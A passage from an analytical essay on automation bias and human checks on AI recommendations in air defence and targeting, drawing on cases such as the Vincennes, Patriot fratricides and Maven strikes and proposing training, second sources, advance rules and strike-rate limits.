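A rare prompt would be harder to dismiss and would take less time overall. A five-second prompt for every missile would use 20 of the 45 seconds in a raid of four. If the prompt appeared for only one track in 20, for example when two sensors disagreed, it would take an average of a quarter of a second per track. But a prompt triggered only by sensor disagreement would miss every error on which the sensors agreed.

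### Practising with an aid that fails

Training is attractive because it takes up the crew's time before an attack rather than during it. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen the aid fail once were much less likely to follow its later wrong diagnosis, and they did not take significantly longer. If the same held in air defence, training would improve the crew's checks with almost no added delay.

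But those students did not have to decide within seconds, and they encountered the final error within hours. An air defence operator might go months between a training failure and a real one. The students' trust also soon recovered, so a single failure on the first day of a course is unlikely to be enough. Trainers would probably have to plant errors regularly in exercises and also count how often the crew rejected good advice, because a crew that learned to doubt everything could easily exceed the limits in the earlier table.

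The kind of failure that crews train on matters as well. Patriot crews needed to know that their software sometimes misidentified aircraft as missiles, and practice with a broken display would not have taught them that. Kahn and colleagues also cite research on drivers who first used a more capable automated system and then trusted a less capable one just as much. A missile crew trained on a simulator that works better than the real equipment could likewise trust the equipment too much.

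People can catch errors only if they can still do the task themselves. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and lose it when they routinely defer to software. They propose that academies teach officers to challenge AI advice, explain their reasoning for the record and keep working when the software is unavailable. They present no tests of these measures, but the West Point experiment gives the measures some indirect support, since cadets who resisted wrong advice were also much better at recognising aircraft. The Senate's draft would have the Pentagon study how AI affects such skills.

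### Evidence from somewhere else

Suppose a second person also catches 40% of the aid's errors. If the two people's misses are independent, 18 of the original 50 errors remain instead of 30, but if both trust the same misleading label on the same screen, all 30 remain. The second check on Vincennes added little because everyone was listening to the same voice circuits.

House members from both parties introduced a bill in July 2026 that addresses part of this problem. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Wesley and Poynton specify that the second source must not be generated by AI alone, and that the requirement would last five years. The bill exempts missile defence.

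The exemption makes sense, but the test for the second source should be whether it could be right when the first is wrong. At Minab, people had manually labelled the building a military target in the official database. A reviewer could have checked Maven's recommendation against the database, found that they agreed, and met the requirement as described. Comparing the recommendation with a recent satellite photograph would have been far more useful, even if AI had made the comparison.

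A second check can take from a fraction of a second to several minutes. Another look with the same radar takes milliseconds but may repeat the first look's mistake. A call to another ship gives better evidence but takes much longer. The crew of the Vincennes probably had time to ask the nearby frigate, whose captain judged the aircraft harmless. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute and a poor radio link. With 45 seconds or less, the second source would have to be connected in advance and appear on the display automatically, though none of the timed experiments tested this.

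### Deciding before the attack

When even a connected display leaves too little time, people have to make the judgement earlier. Wesley and Poynton give the example of a commander who lets an autonomous system attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour in a defined area. The commander sets the boundaries, what counts as a target, how certain the system must be, and the conditions for stopping. These decisions can take days and involve lawyers, pilots and engineers, whom the commander could not consult in the last 11 seconds.

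An air defence crew could do the same with protected zones. A rule might bar the software from firing without approval at anything inside a civil airway that is flying at an airliner's height and speed. The rule would take no time to apply. An attacker could hardly exploit it with a sea-skimming missile, but could with a bomber that flew like an airliner. Iranian military aircraft had used commercial airways before the loss of Flight 655. Whoever draws the zone has to decide how much of that risk the ship should bear.

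For planned strikes, judging earlier mostly means keeping target data up to date. Central Command's changes after Minab include tighter procedures for refreshing targets. A stricter rule would automatically remove any target from the strike list if nobody had compared it with a new photograph within, say, a year. Officers can ignore an alert, but this rule would require them to make the comparison to keep the target on the list.

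Commanders can also limit the pace of strikes. In a sworn statement quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. A 15-minute comparison for each target would take 500 hours of work, enough to occupy 16 analysts on eight-hour shifts for four days. Ten analysts could check only 320 targets a day, and the commander could cap daily strikes at that number until more analysts arrived. Under such a limit, the force would miss some opportunities, particularly against moving targets.

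A ship's crew cannot limit the pace of an enemy's missile attack, but it can divide the tracks among more people. Two operators facing four missiles have about 22 seconds for each, instead of the 11 that one operator would have, provided they do not have to spend the extra time talking to each other.

### Cases the rule did not foresee

People also made a judgement in advance when they set the broad criteria that led Patriot to classify a Tornado as a missile. A faulty rule repeats its mistake whenever the same circumstances arise, while an operator who misreads a screen makes only one. A rule that wrongly matched one friendly flight in 10,000 would have marked about four of the 41,000 flown during the 2003 invasion as missiles.

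Testing can find some of these faults beforehand, but only in situations the testers thought of. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts a serious military case for autonomy and speed, but warns that AI's behaviour cannot be reliably predicted outside the conditions of its training. This is more of a problem in cities and ground fighting than at sea, where there are fewer kinds of object and the criteria can be narrower.

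The usual safeguard is to return unusual cases to a person, as the directive provides for when a weapon cannot finish its task within its limits. This leaves the operator with the hardest decisions, often after a long period of watching the system handle everything else and with the least time to decide, which in missile defence may be one second.

A more practical task for that person is to check whether the rule's assumptions still hold. Gettysburg's crew did not know that their identification equipment was faulty, and they could not have found out by studying a single track more carefully. If five of the 20 friendly aircraft in the area fail to answer the ship's queries, the crew should stop the software from treating a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. They can check this between raids, when they have minutes instead of seconds.
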